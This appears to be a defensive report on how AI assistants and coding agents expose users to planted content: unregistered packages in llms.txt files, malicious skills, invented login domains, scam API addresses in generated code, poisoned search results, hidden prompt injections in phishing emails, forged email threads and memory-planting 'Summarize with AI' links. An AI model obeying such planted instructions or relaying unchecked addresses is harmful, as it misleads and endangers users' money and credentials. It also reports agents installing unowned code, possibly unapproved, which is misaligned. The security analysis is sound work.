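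In August 2026 researchers at an Israeli startup published a study of these files. Schneier (2026) quotes the main results in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*. The researchers scanned 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, large technology companies and Fortune 500 companies. They found 8,265 files. Of these, 120, each on a different site, pointed to an unregistered package or domain. Ars Technica's *Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed unowned code inside corporate networks* (2026) reports 227 install commands for unowned code. TechRadar lists renamed or abandoned packages, copying errors and model-written documentation among the possible causes.

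The researchers registered a handful of the names and published packages that only contacted their server and recorded which programs had started each installation. Within an hour, one had run inside a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more reports followed from other large companies and startups. The programs included Claude, OpenAI's Codex, and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research. The demonstration shows that agents in company networks install packages based on a vendor's documentation, though the records don't show whether an employee had approved the commands.

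Most llms.txt files probably expose nobody, because nothing reads them. Ahrefs' *97% of llms.txt Files Never Get Read (137,000 Sites Analyzed)* is based on server logs and live traffic. However, the documentation of popular developer tools, where install commands appear, is more likely to be among the 3% that are read. The format also doesn't make a file trustworthy. Common Crawl's *What is actually inside llms.txt* found that 2.54% of the files in its collection came from parked domains advertising themselves to agents, and that a small share contained instructions aimed at the model.

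A mention on the vendor's own site is not enough to confirm a package, so an agent should also compare the date the vendor's page first mentioned the package with the date it was registered. If the registration came later, a stranger may have claimed the name.

TechRadar recommends that companies clean up their documentation and that agents stop treating documentation as instructions to execute. Companies can clean up their documentation by looking up every name in the file each time they publish it. The rule for agents can't be absolute, since a user who asks an agent to install a product wants it to follow the product's instructions. A more practical rule is that an agent may take a command from documentation but must check the package before running the command.

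### Approving a skill and keeping it safe

Suppose an accounting firm wants its agents to use a skill that copies receipts into a spreadsheet. Someone at the firm first reads every file in the skill, including the scripts, and lists every outside address it uses. If the skill sends agents to a web page for instructions, the reviewer either saves a copy of the page, checks it and changes the skill to use that copy, or rejects the skill. The firm can also refuse any skill that contains compiled programs or archives, which are hard to review. ClawHub already refuses such skills, and Trail of Bits thinks skills lose little useful functionality under this rule.

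Such a review takes time, and few employees could do it themselves. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* notes that the people who install skills are often not developers. Trail of Bits recommends that organisations keep a curated collection of skills, and Antipov (2026), in *26 000 ИИ-агентов скачали «полезный инструмент»*, suggests an internal catalogue. But employees then have to wait for new skills, and some will install them on their own if the wait is long.

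The firm then pins the approved version by keeping its own copy. Pinning would have protected anyone who installed the Paperclip copies before 11 July, but not anyone who installed them later. Pinning also delays security fixes, so somebody has to review new versions regularly.

Comparing each update with the approved copy is much quicker than reviewing the whole skill again. A spelling correction needs no further review, but a new script, outside address or setup step should trigger a full one. If the skill installs software from its repository, the comparison has to cover that software too, because the Paperclip attacker altered that software five days before changing the skills. A language model can help by summarising the changes, but it shouldn't give the final approval, since the publisher may have written the text to mislead the model.

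The receipts skill needs to read one folder and write one spreadsheet. It doesn't need email, the internet or the firm's other files. Because a skill uses the agent's permissions, the firm has to limit the agent, for instance by running this task in a separate session that can access only the folder and the spreadsheet. Narrow permissions can interfere with legitimate work. If clients email their receipts, the agent would need access to the mailbox to collect them, and could then also read the bank statements there. A small conventional program could avoid this by moving the receipts into the folder, so that the agent never opens the mailbox.

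Scripts, like packages, should run in an isolated environment that contains no passwords or keys. Unit 42 recommends comparing the addresses a skill contacts with those in its documentation. Blocking unlisted addresses is safer than recording requests to them, because a single request can send out a stolen key. But isolation doesn't protect users from bad advice, such as that of the financial skill on ClawHub, which could have harmed users without opening any of their files.

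The firm can pin a tool server in the same way if it runs on the firm's own computers. It can't pin a remote server, because the operator can change the program at any moment. The assistant's software can save the approved tool descriptions and stop if they change, but the operator can alter the server's behaviour without changing the descriptions. The main protection is to send the server little data and give it an account with few permissions, read-only where possible. It also helps to choose a server run by a company that already holds the data. For example, a mail provider that runs its own server learns little about a user's mail that it didn't already know.

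Removing a malicious skill from the marketplace doesn't remove installed copies, so the firm needs a record of which agents have which version, and logs of what they ran. Zenity Labs advises treating a machine as compromised if the malicious program ran on it. If the firm can't rule out that the program ran, it should replace every password and key that the agent could access.

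## Giving a web address for a login page, a service or an interface

A web address takes less work to check than a skill, because one short part of it, the domain name, shows who controls the site. But the assistant often has to supply the address itself. When a user asks where to log in to a bank, or wants code that connects to an online service, the assistant may write an address from memory, and that address may look right but be wrong.

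### Which part of an address shows who controls it

In `https://help.example.com/account/login`, the hostname is `help.example.com`, and everything after it is the path to a page on that site. A hostname is easiest to read from the right. The ending `com` is the top-level domain, and `example.com` is the registrable domain, the part someone registers. Whoever registered it can normally create any subdomain to its left, such as `help` (Chiba, Nakano and Koide, *ClaimMirage*, 2026). Under endings such as `.co.uk`, the registrable domain has three parts, so software should use a maintained list of these endings instead of counting dots.

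People who read a hostname from the left can mistake an attacker's address for a company's. The hostname `example.com.login.test` starts with `example.com`, but its registrable domain is `login.test`, whose owner can put anything in front of it. Hyphens can also mislead people, because `help-example.test` is a separate domain that anyone could own, while `help.example.test` belongs to the owner of `example.test`.

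A model can invent any part of an address. In the table, the company's real domain is `example.com`.

| Invented part | Example | What the user gets | Can an outsider claim it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path | `example.com/new-login` | Usually an error page on the company's own site | No |
| Subdomain | `new-login.example.com` | Usually nothing | No |
| Domain | `example-login.test` | Nothing, until somebody registers the domain | Yes |

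The first two answers in the last column assume that the company controls everything under its domain. But many sites let the public publish pages, and their domains show who runs the site but not who wrote the page. *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people* (Keverenge, 2026) describes attackers who used ChatGPT's custom chatbot feature to publish a chatbot called "Plus 5.6" on the real ChatGPT site. It directed people to a fake security check with instructions to run a command that could install malware.

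### Netcraft's 2025 test

Netcraft, a company that finds and removes phishing sites (pages that imitate a real business to collect passwords or payments), ran the best-known test of login addresses. In the test, described in *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* (July 2025), its researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models where to log in to 50 brands. They asked ordinary questions, such as a request for help from someone who had lost a bookmark. The models answered without searching the web.

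Over several rounds, the models gave 131 different hostnames on 97 domains. The right brand owned 64 of the domains (66%). Another 28 (29%) were unregistered, parked or inactive, and 5 (5%) belonged to unrelated businesses.

Netcraft did not report that any of the 97 domains was a phishing site, and it described the five unrelated businesses as legitimate. Many people have since wrongly said it found that a third of the addresses were phishing sites. Cyber Security News, for example, ran the story under a headline about AI tools directing users to phishing sites. Netcraft may have caused the confusion itself, because its press release *AI-Powered Phishing, Quishing and Scalable Spoofing* cites the 34% to support a claim that model errors are driving traffic to phishing sites. SC Media's *Incorrect links output by LLMs could lead to phishing, researchers say* more accurately calls the links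 "inaccurate".

Search Engine Journal made a smaller mistake by applying the percentages to the 131 hostnames instead of the 97 domains. Netcraft made the same mistake in its opening paragraph.

The test counted each different domain once, so the 34% is the share of those domains that were wrong, not the chance of getting a wrong answer, although Netcraft writes that more than one in three users could end up on a site the brand doesn't own. If a model gave the right domain 99 times and a wrong one once, half of the domains on the list would be wrong, but only 1% of the answers. The error rate per answer could be much lower than 34%, but the published figures aren't enough to calculate it. An attacker also couldn't have claimed all 28 inactive domains, since a parked domain already has an owner.

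Netcraft found a link to a real phishing page in a different product, the AI search engine Perplexity. When somebody asked it for the Wells Fargo login page, the first link led to an imitation of the bank's site on Google Sites, a free service for building web pages. The real site appeared further down. Perplexity had not invented the address, and its registrable domain belonged to Google, so a check that looked only for a reputable domain would have approved it. Comparing that domain with Wells Fargo's own would have revealed the mismatch.

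### Four search products in 2026

Netcraft tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in June 2026, this time with web search. It asked about the login pages of several of the world's largest banks and retail brands, and collected 2,905 responses containing 20,706 links. According to Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*, 1.7% of the responses (about 49) contained a malicious link, and 0.28% of all links (about 58) were malicious.

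The 1.7% is closer to what a user experiences, but it probably overstates the danger of a single question, because an average response had seven links and a user may click only the first. In one example from Netcraft, the first link in a Copilot answer led to a fake Wells Fargo login page, but Netcraft doesn't report how often the first link was malicious. Perplexity returned the most malicious results, but Netcraft gives no figures for individual products, so it's unclear how large the differences were.

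The 34% and 1.7% figures measure different things, so they don't show that the problem shrank in a year. The first counts domains that the brand didn't control, most of them inactive, while the second counts responses with a link that could harm the user immediately. Netcraft argues that the danger has moved from invented addresses to malicious pages that assistants find by searching. That is plausible, but the 2025 test used models without search and the 2026 test used search products, so the use of search may explain more of the difference than any change over the year. An assistant that answers from memory can presumably still invent login addresses.

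A later study by the company Podqi does give a figure for each product. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that Podqi asked chatbots questions about 151 brands, including where to buy their goods. Risky shops appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. These rates are higher partly because Podqi counted sellers of knockoffs as risky, as well as sites that impersonated a retailer. Of the answers that showed a risky shop, 57% recommended it and 9% warned against it.

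Both companies found that customers of smaller brands face more risk. In Netcraft's 2025 test, credit unions and regional banks did worse than global companies, probably because the models' training data contained less about them. A tester who asks only about famous brands will therefore underestimate the risk.

InternetUA's *Користувач втратив $2,1 млн після фішингового посилання з відповіді ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a cryptocurrency user lost about $2.1 million after asking ChatGPT where to exchange one token for another. The user followed a link to a site that looked like the right service, connected a wallet and approved a transaction that gave the site unlimited access to a token. The thieves took the money within seconds. An investigator traced the payments, but the link no longer appeared when the investigator asked ChatGPT the question in several languages, so the evidence that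 ChatGPT supplied it is mainly the victim's account.

### Unit 42's predicted domains

In *Phantom Squatting*, published on 30 June 2026, Unit 42 looked for invented domains on a much larger scale, using 685,339 prompts covering 913 brands. Two models produced 2.1 million different addresses, of which 37% did not lead to anything. Threat databases flagged 13,229 of the 2.1 million (0.61%) as malicious. About two thirds of those were malware sites, and a sixth were phishing sites.

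These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. The researchers wrote prompts to exploit known weaknesses, such as a model's tendency to treat a service as real when the question implies that it exists. They also discarded answers that contained no address, including "I don't know" responses. The two models tested were small and cheap, and were released in April and June 2025. Larger current models with web search may do considerably better, but Unit 42 didn't test any.

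The model whose addresses failed less often posed the greater danger, because it invented domains more often. Its addresses failed 27.5% of the time, compared with 44.6% for the other model. It invented the domain in 20% of its failures, which works out at about 5.5% of all its addresses. By the same calculation, the other model invented the domain in about 3% of its addresses. A builder comparing models should count invented domains separately from broken links.

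Unit 42 also claims that it found about 250,000 unregistered domains, which is hard to reconcile with its own breakdown of the failures. It classes 49.7% of the failures as invented paths and 39.5% as invented subdomains, both on existing domains. The other 10.8%, about 87,630 addresses, had an invented domain. Each address contains one registrable domain, so these addresses could include at most about 87,630 unregistered domains.

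Unit 42 may have sorted the addresses by their form. One of its cases lists three invented addresses that begin with a subdomain, such as `admin` or `billing`, but the domain itself was also unregistered at the time. If Unit 42 counted these as subdomain errors, the 250,000 could be correct and its description of the categories wrong. The path category has a similar problem. Unit 42 says it tested addresses with the domain name system, which looks up only the hostname, so a wrong path could not have caused a failure. Until Unit 42 explains its categories, the 250,000 is best treated as an unconfirmed upper figure.

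Unit 42 then monitored its list for new registrations. It says attackers registered some of the domains 18 to 51 days after its models produced them. On 8 March 2026, for example, both models invented addresses on a domain that resembled the one used by a national postal service's online marketplace. An attacker registered the domain on 31 March and put up a phishing site. Another attacker used a domain from the list to distribute a malicious Android app that imitated a postal service's own.

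These cases show that models and attackers sometimes choose the same domain, but not that the attackers got the idea from a model. Models and attackers both tend to combine a brand with a likely word such as "login", "app" or "business", and attackers were doing this long before chatbots existed. In the postal marketplace case, files on the server showed that the attacker had built the phishing site with an AI coding assistant, but that isn't evidence that the assistant suggested the domain. In another case, the attacker had registered the domain 11 months before Unit 42's models produced it.

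Unit 42 does not report what share of the domains on its list attackers registered. It also does not report how often they registered similar domains that the models had not produced, which would be a useful comparison. Churilov compared published and unpublished package names in this way and found no detectable difference. Unit 42 has no evidence that an assistant sent anyone to the sites that attackers registered. Its parent company sells products that block malicious addresses, and Unit 42 recommends them in the study.

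The study can still help a company protect its customers. If two models keep producing the same domain, even with little randomness in their settings, it is reasonable for the company to register that domain in advance or watch it. Netcraft rightly argues that registering every possible variation is impractical, but a company could register the few that models produce most often.

### Malicious addresses in generated code

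A program also needs a web address to use an online service, because it sends its requests to the service's interface, often called an API, at a fixed address. If that address belongs to an attacker, the program sends the attacker the user's data or money each time it runs, and the user may never look at the address.

*Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from November 2024 in which a user asked ChatGPT for a script to buy a token on the Solana blockchain. The first versions were harmless. Then the user specified a legitimate trading platform that had no official interface for trading. ChatGPT gave the address of a fake interface, in code that sent the private key to the user's wallet to that address. The script had errors, so the user went through several rounds of debugging with ChatGPT before it ran. Within 30 minutes, the wallet had been emptied of about $2,500.

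The attackers had planted documentation for the fake interface on GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites that developers trust. Netcraft, which investigated the same operation, found dozens of repositories promoting the interface from accounts with convincing profiles and coding histories. At least five developers had copied the malicious code into their own public projects. Some of those projects showed signs of being built with AI coding tools, and a future model trained on them could learn the address.

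Chen and colleagues then tested how often models do this without searching the web. They began with 28,570 pages from databases of known scams. A language model read each page and wrote programming tasks that might use what the page offered. Four models from 2024 wrote code for more than 265,000 of these tasks, and three detection services checked every address in the code. On average, 4.24% of the programs contained a malicious address. The tasks came from scam pages, many of them about cryptocurrency, so the rate for everyday programming should be lower.

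For a harder test, the researchers took 1,377 prompts that had drawn malicious code from all four models and gave them to seven models released in 2025. The share of prompts that produced malicious code ranged from 12.9% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 47.3% (DeepSeek Chat v3.1). A quarter of the prompts mentioned a scam address, but excluding them left the range almost the same, at about 14% to 49%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was lowest largely because it refused 40% of the prompts. When it did write code, 22.3% of the results were malicious, close to GPT-5's 24.7%.

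*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) gives older figures for this test, 1,559 prompts and a range of 12.7–43.8%, which come from an earlier version of the paper on the test. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with models from 2026.

General safety filters hardly helped. OpenAI's moderation service flagged none of the 3,452 malicious programs, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 8.4%. Such filters are designed to detect harmful content, and the code looked normal apart from the address. Letting GPT-4o search the web, with an instruction to check every address, reduced its rate from 50.0% to 29.4%.

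Chen and colleagues recommend extracting every address from the finished code and checking it with detection services before the user sees the code. This takes little effort and is worth doing. It would have caught every malicious address in their results, but only because they used the same kind of service to decide which addresses were malicious. An address that no service has recorded would still get through. During the audit, the researchers found 62 malicious domains that were missing from a major scam database.

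A stricter rule is to use only an address that appears in the service's own documentation, and to tell the user if no official interface exists. In the Solana case, telling the user that there was no official interface would have prevented the theft. Software can also look for code that sends a private key to a server, since a wallet's owner should never need to do that.

### Starting from the organisation's own domain

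To give the address of a login page, the assistant should first find the organisation's domain, then accept an address only if it is on that domain. This is much more reliable than judging whether an address looks genuine. The domain should come from a source that a stranger can't easily edit, such as a regulator's register or a list that the assistant's builder maintains. Ordinary software can then check that the registrable domains match exactly. In comments to SC Media, Nicole Carignan of the security company Darktrace similarly suggested replacing hostnames that a model generates with ones from a source.

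Models are fairly accurate at giving the domains of famous brands. Chiba and colleagues asked five open models for the official domains of 64 brands, mostly in technology, and each model got between 54 and 61 right. A builder who relied on one of these models would still get 3 to 10 of the domains wrong, and the models would probably do worse on smaller organisations.

Letting a model judge an address by reading it is risky, because the attacker chose the words. Chiba and colleagues gave models made-up domains that combined a misspelled brand with various phrases. When the prompt included the brand's real domain for comparison, Llama 3.3 70B flagged 90.2% of the suspicious domains containing harmless phrases such as "not-archived", but only 44.8% of those containing denials such as "not-phishing". In another set-up, words such as "official" made the model more suspicious. An exact comparison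 of domains isn't affected by such wording.

When the domains match, the assistant should open the address to confirm that the page exists and see whether it forwards elsewhere. Pogorelec (2026), in *A fake ChatGPT billing email is after your OpenAI password*, describes a Google link that forwarded readers to a copy of OpenAI's login page. The comparison therefore has to use the final address. If anyone can publish on the domain, a match does not show that a particular page is genuine. It is often simplest to give the organisation's home page and let the user click the login button there.

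### When the domain is different

Many companies own dozens of domains, so an address that differs from a company's main domain isn't necessarily fake. *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026) tested whether four models could tell which domains belonged to 36 frequently imitated brands. When they relied on memory, the models missed 74–92% of the domains the brands owned, because they nearly always answered "no". Web search did not reliably help, partly because the search tool often failed.

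The models did much better with registration records (WHOIS), which are public and can show who registered a domain, when, and through which company. With these records, they missed only 20–33% of brands' real domains in most set-ups, and were almost always right when they attributed a domain to a brand. The best set-up wrongly approved 1 of 1,795 outside domains and missed 295 of 1,498 real ones. An assistant should err in this direction, because users can lose their savings if it approves a fake domain, whereas missing a real one only delays them.

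But the result is probably too favourable. The researchers largely used registration records to decide which domains each brand owned, so the models received much of the same evidence that determined the correct answers. Some brands also hide their registration details behind a privacy service. An attacker might enter a brand's name in the record, so the assistant should also check whether the registrar and the servers that handle the domain match those of the brand's other domains, as Unit 42 does.

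A domain's age is useful mainly as a warning when the domain is new. A bank's login page is unlikely to be on a domain registered last week, but an old domain can be malicious too. Mashood and Nabeel cite research in which nearly 60% of abusive domains that combined a brand with other words lasted more than 1,000 days.

A clean reputation is no evidence that a new domain is safe. Detection services rely on earlier reports, and nobody has had time to report a domain registered this morning. In Unit 42's cases, attackers put up malicious pages within hours of registering the domain. A bad reputation is still a good reason to reject an address.

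The builder also has to keep the list of official domains up to date. When the British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley stopped trading independently, scammers set up copies of its online shop. Android Authority reported in June 2026 that such copies had appeared in ChatGPT's results. If an assistant has a record that a shop has closed, it can tell the user instead of searching for the shop's replacement.

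If the assistant can't confirm that an address belongs to the organisation, it should leave the address out and suggest the official app already on the user's phone or a saved bookmark. A user who has neither can use the address printed on a bank card or statement.

### One login page, from request to answer

A member of a small credit union has lost the bookmark for its login page and asks an assistant for the address. The credit union's domain is `example.com`, but the assistant has not yet confirmed this and produces `https://members-example.test/login` from memory. That second domain is registered, the page loads, and no detection service has flagged it.

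The assistant sets this address aside and looks up the credit union in the financial regulator's register, which lists a different domain, `example.com`, as its website. The registration record for `members-example.test` is three weeks old and hides the owner's name, so nothing connects the domain to the credit union. Its clean reputation isn't evidence that it is safe, because the domain is so new. The assistant decides not to give the address, though it has no proof that the page is a scam.

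It then opens the home page at `example.com` and finds that the login button leads to `https://example.banking.test`, a third domain whose registration record lists a software company. A strict ownership check would reject this domain, but many small institutions pay another company to run their online banking. The credit union's own site links to the page, which is much better evidence that the page is genuine than anything on the page itself.

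The assistant gives the user the address of the credit union's home page and explains that the login button leads to the outside company's site. This takes the user one extra click, but if the credit union changes its banking provider, the home page will still lead to the right place, whereas a saved link to the old provider might not.

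## Using search results and messages that may have been planted

Unlike a web address, a phone number or a command that a user pastes into a terminal contains nothing that shows who controls it. An assistant has to judge it largely by the page or message where it appeared, which an attacker may have planted.

### From a planted page to an answer

Suppose a traveller asks an assistant for an airline's phone number to change a flight. A scammer has published a page whose heading repeats that question almost word for word, followed by the airline's name and the scammer's number. A search engine's crawler, a program that collects web pages, has copied the page into the engine's index. When the traveller asks, the engine ranks the indexed pages that seem relevant. The assistant's software selects the passages that best match the question, and the model rewrites them as an answer that contains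 the scammer's number.

Someone who opened the page might have noticed that it repeated the phone number 20 times, or that a page about flights was on a school's website. The assistant's rewritten answer leaves out these signs and has the same tone and layout whether the number came from the airline or a scammer. A link to the source helps only if the traveller opens it, and someone who just wants to make a call has little reason to.

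Security researchers call this search poisoning. It is older than AI assistants, but scammers now write pages for assistants too. The security company Aurascape reports that scammers use generative engine optimisation, which means writing pages that AI systems are likely to select and quote. Honest businesses do the same, so a page written for AI systems isn't necessarily a scam.

An attacker can influence both which passages the software selects and how they affect the model's answer. Selection often depends on how closely a passage resembles the question, so an attacker can improve a passage's chances by repeating the wording that users are likely to choose. In Karunanidhi's memory experiment, this was enough for false notes to outrank trusted ones. Once a page is in the prompt, its wording can change the recommendation, as it did in half of Caville and colleagues' trials. Neither experiment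 shows how much work it takes to get a planted page indexed and ranked by a live search engine.

In some known attacks, an assistant passed on the attacker's content. In others, the attacker only used an assistant's name, or nobody knows whether the assistant was fooled.

| Planted content | What the assistant did | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| Fake airline phone numbers | Gave them as the airline's own | Users of AI summaries reported losing money to fake support numbers |
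| Fake download sites for free PC tools | Reportedly linked to some of them, though ordinary search results were the main route | Malware infections, with no count of those that began with a chatbot |
| Shared ChatGPT and Grok conversations | Nothing, since the victim found them through Google | At least one infected computer |
| Hidden instructions in phishing emails | Unknown outside tests | No confirmed victim |
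| Links that plant preferences in an assistant's memory | Stored the preference in a demonstration | None confirmed |

### Fake phone numbers

In December 2025 Aurascape reported that Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, had given several fraudulent phone numbers as Emirates support and reservation lines, along with step-by-step booking instructions. According to Eastgate Software's summary of the findings, Perplexity also recommended a fake Emirates number. The scammers had put their numbers on compromised government sites and university pages, and in blogs, YouTube descriptions and Yelp reviews.

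Qi Deng, Aurascape's lead security researcher, stresses that the models did not invent these numbers. Deng says attackers are "quietly rewriting the web that AI systems read". The published examples don't show how often assistants repeat a planted number.

Some users have been defrauded after calling phone numbers from AI summaries. The technology site Gizbot describes a man who called a number from a Google AI summary and gave his card details to someone who sounded professional. He hung up when the person kept adding fees, but hours later he found unauthorised charges and blocked them. Months earlier, a Reddit user had reported that the same feature gave a fake Southwest Airlines number.

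The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has two entries about such scams in its database of AI incidents. OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025) mentions financial losses, and OECD's *Google AI Overviews Reduce Publisher Traffic and Enable Fraud* (2025) says scammers also got fake numbers into OpenAI's answers. The entries appeared a day apart and have AI-generated summaries, so they may be based on the same few cases. Nobody seems to have published a total for the losses.

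Assistants rarely decline to give a phone number. In *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, a test by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode supplied one in 99% of cases and ChatGPT in 97%. The 36% in the title covers all wrong numbers, including any that are simply out of date, so it isn't a scam rate. But answering this readily is dangerous when a company has no phone line, because any number the assistant finds must then come from somebody else.

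### Why a trusted domain is weak evidence

An assistant that accepts phone numbers only from reputable domains, such as those of governments and universities, can still pass on a scammer's number if outsiders can upload files to the site or have broken into it. Analysts at the security company ZeroFox searched for a major travel brand's contact number and found a fake one in a PDF on a University of Michigan share drive. They then found dozens of similar PDFs.

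A university's domain is evidence only for facts about the university itself, even if nobody has hacked it. Its admissions page is a good source for the admissions office's phone number, but not for an airline's. An assistant should check whether the domain's owner is responsible for the fact in question and whether the owner's staff wrote that part of the site.

### Many pages, one source

Agreement between pages can also mislead. In *Engine Fault*, Woodard (2025) describes a campaign that impersonated 14 airlines, including KLM, Delta and Lufthansa, on more than 150 fake support pages, or about 11 per airline if spread evenly. An assistant that required three matching pages before giving a phone number might have found all three in this one campaign.

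Suppose an assistant finds the same number on five pages, and pages of this kind are wrong 5% of the time. If the five publishers each obtained the number separately, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. If four of them copied the fifth, the chance is 5%, which is 160,000 times as high.

An assistant usually can't tell whether pages are copies. But if there is even a 10% chance that all five share an origin, the chance that all are wrong is about 0.5%, or 1 in 200. Finding five more pages like these would hardly lower that risk, but finding one that is clearly independent would lower it a lot. The true risk may be higher than 1 in 200, because the 5% is based on ordinary mistakes, and scammers concentrate on questions where a wrong answer makes them money.

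Pages probably share an origin if they credit the same source, contain the same odd sentence, or appeared within days of one another. Different wording is weak evidence that pages are independent, since a scammer can have a model rewrite a page 100 times. It also helps to search for the phone number itself, because a support number listed for several unrelated airlines probably belongs to none of them.

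Treating copied listings as a single source makes it harder for an assistant to help people reach small businesses. A plumber may have no website and appear only in directories that copy from one another, so the assistant may find only one independent source for a correct phone number.

### Downloads that work as promised

In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a campaign that used more than 150 domains to offer fake downloads of free PC tools, such as the hardware monitor HWMonitor and the PDF program PDFgear. The attackers wanted to use other people's computers to earn cryptocurrency without permission, which is called cryptojacking. They chose several tools that are popular with owners of powerful graphics cards, because computers with those cards earn more.

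Microsoft has strong evidence for the campaign but weaker evidence that chatbots contributed to it. Most victims in its account started from an ordinary search engine. In April, Microsoft saw reports that chatbots had answered requests for software with links to the attackers' domains. Scan records for those domains also listed chatbots as a possible source of visitors. The records don't show how many people arrived that way, and someone who copied a link from a chatbot to scan it might produce a similar record. Microsoft says its example doesn't indicate a systemic problem with any particular AI service.

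The download contained the real tool and a malicious file that loaded when the user started it. This file silently installed ScreenConnect, a legitimate remote support program, which gave the attackers access to the computer. They then installed mining software that stopped whenever the user was active or the graphics card was busy. They could have used this access to steal data or install ransomware.

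The victim therefore got a working tool on a computer that seemed normal. Positive reviews from such users would be sincere but would not show that the download was safe. Likewise, an assistant can't tell that a downloaded program is safe by running it and seeing it do its job.

### Shared conversations on an assistant's own site

Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* describes an attack from December 2025 that exploited people's trust in assistants. A Mac user searched Google for a way to clear disk space. Two links near the top of the results led to chatbot conversations that an attacker had created, one on ChatGPT's website and one on Grok's.

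The user opened the ChatGPT conversation, which looked like ordinary troubleshooting advice, and pasted its command into the terminal. The command installed malware that prompted the user for the Mac's password and was designed to steal saved passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Huntress found similar results for several other phrasings of the question.

The victim had not asked ChatGPT anything, so checking its answers to users more carefully would not have prevented this. The assistants supplied only a familiar name, a page layout and a domain. Huntress advises users not to trust what other people publish on a platform just because they trust the platform.

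Accounts differ on how people reached these pages. Huntress emphasises search ranking, while Malwarebytes' *Google ads funnel Mac users to poisoned AI chats* (2025) attributes the same campaign's traffic to advertising. Techedt's *Kaspersky uncovers macOS malware campaign abusing ChatGPT chat-sharing feature* (2025) describes a related campaign in which paid Google ads led to a shared conversation posing as an installation guide for ChatGPT Atlas. The difference affects the remedy because Google can review ads before showing them but doesn't approve ordinary web pages in advance.

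An assistant could still relay such a conversation if its search returned the page. A builder should make the software treat shared conversations as posts by unknown users, even those on the assistant's own domain. Otherwise, the model may mistake an attacker's text for genuine advice from another assistant.

### Email summaries

Attackers can also reach an assistant by emailing its user, without having to influence a search engine. IT Brew (2025) reported in July on a researcher who hid a command in an email so that Google's Gemini showed a false security alert in its summary. The bug-bounty platform 0din rated the risk as moderate because the user still has to act on the alert, according to TechSpot. Fox News reported that Google said at the time it had not seen attackers use this technique.

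By October 2026 attackers were trying something similar in phishing emails. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign analysed by the security company Barracuda. The email contained a password-protected attachment for the human reader and hidden instructions for any assistant that summarised the inbox. A reader who ignored the email might see it again in the summary, described as urgent. The email came from a public-sector domain, which helped it pass filters that rely on the sender's reputation.

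In another of Barracuda's examples, an invoice contained hidden instructions for the assistant to add a priority task of changing a supplier's payment details. Arntz (2026) points out in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* that such text can affect the summary only if the mail software passes it to the model. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

Barracuda recommends removing hidden text and invisible characters from an email before it reaches the model. This would stop attacks like the one the security company Forcepoint tested in August 2026, which Gibney describes in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*. But Ahmed (2026) reports in *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* that Gibney's team showed in September that the attack can work without hidden text or commands.

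For that test, the researchers wrote an email that seemed to contain a second, later message with its own sender, date and subject. The original text mentioned an unpaid invoice for €8,650 and a supplier review on 24 August. The forged message changed these to €46,200 and 3 September. 三村 (2026) reports in *AIメール要約は隠しテキストなしでも偽情報に誘導可能* that the false amount and date appeared in all 60 summaries, ten for each of six versions of the email. For the three versions that also included a command to the model, the summaries left out all four correct facts the researchers were looking for.

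The researchers ran the model with almost no randomness, so the ten runs of each email were probably nearly identical. These 60 results are therefore better described as six successes out of six, with one mail program and no safeguards. They show that a filter for hidden text or suspicious commands can miss an attack, but not how often commercial products would fail.

Mail software can make this forgery less convincing because it has a record of which messages the server delivered and when. It can give the model each delivered message separately, with those details, and label everything in the body, including any quoted replies, as text from the sender. Removing quoted replies would be simpler, but people often forward them for good reasons. The labels wouldn't stop a sender from lying about an invoice, though they would stop the lie from looking like a later message from somebody else.

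Barracuda also recommends that a person approve payments and changes to supplier details. The approver needs to see the original message and confirm the change by calling a number already on file. Someone who reads only the assistant's summary could approve a request the attacker wrote.

### Preferences planted in memory

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were trying to plant recommendations for themselves in the notes that many assistants keep about their users. They mainly used web page buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt to summarize the page and remember the site as a trusted source. If this works, the saved note can influence an answer weeks later, when the user has forgotten the button.

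Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different prompts of this kind in links from email traffic. They came from 31 real businesses, including a security vendor. Several promoted sites that gave health or financial advice. Free tools make it easy for website owners to add such a button. Microsoft counted attempts and says their success varied by assistant and over time, so the figures don't show how many users' recommendations changed.

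An outside attacker could benefit from a preference that an honest business planted. Microsoft notes that many of these sites have comment sections or forums, and that an assistant told to trust a site may also trust what strangers post there. This is the same mistake as trusting everything on a university's domain, except that a planted preference can affect every later conversation.

A builder can make the assistant show a filled-in prompt and wait for the user to send it. This safeguard is weak if users send prompts without reading them, so it is better to save a preference for a source only when the user typed it. The software should also record where each preference came from, and should never skip a check because of one. A user may want a favourite newspaper to come first in news summaries, but that doesn't make a phone number in the newspaper's comment section more likely to be correct.

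### What the companies changed

Microsoft says that Copilot filters known forms of prompt injection, separates the user's instructions from outside content, and lets users view and delete memories. It also says that it monitors for new attacks. In several cases, previously reported behaviour no longer occurred, which is encouraging but doesn't show how often the defences succeed.

After the 2025 email demonstration, Google told reporters that it was adding several layers of defence against prompt injection in Gemini. These defences would do little against a page that only gives a false phone number. Google doesn't seem to have announced a specific change to AI Overviews after the phone scams, and neither OpenAI nor Perplexity seems to have described what it changed in response to these campaigns.

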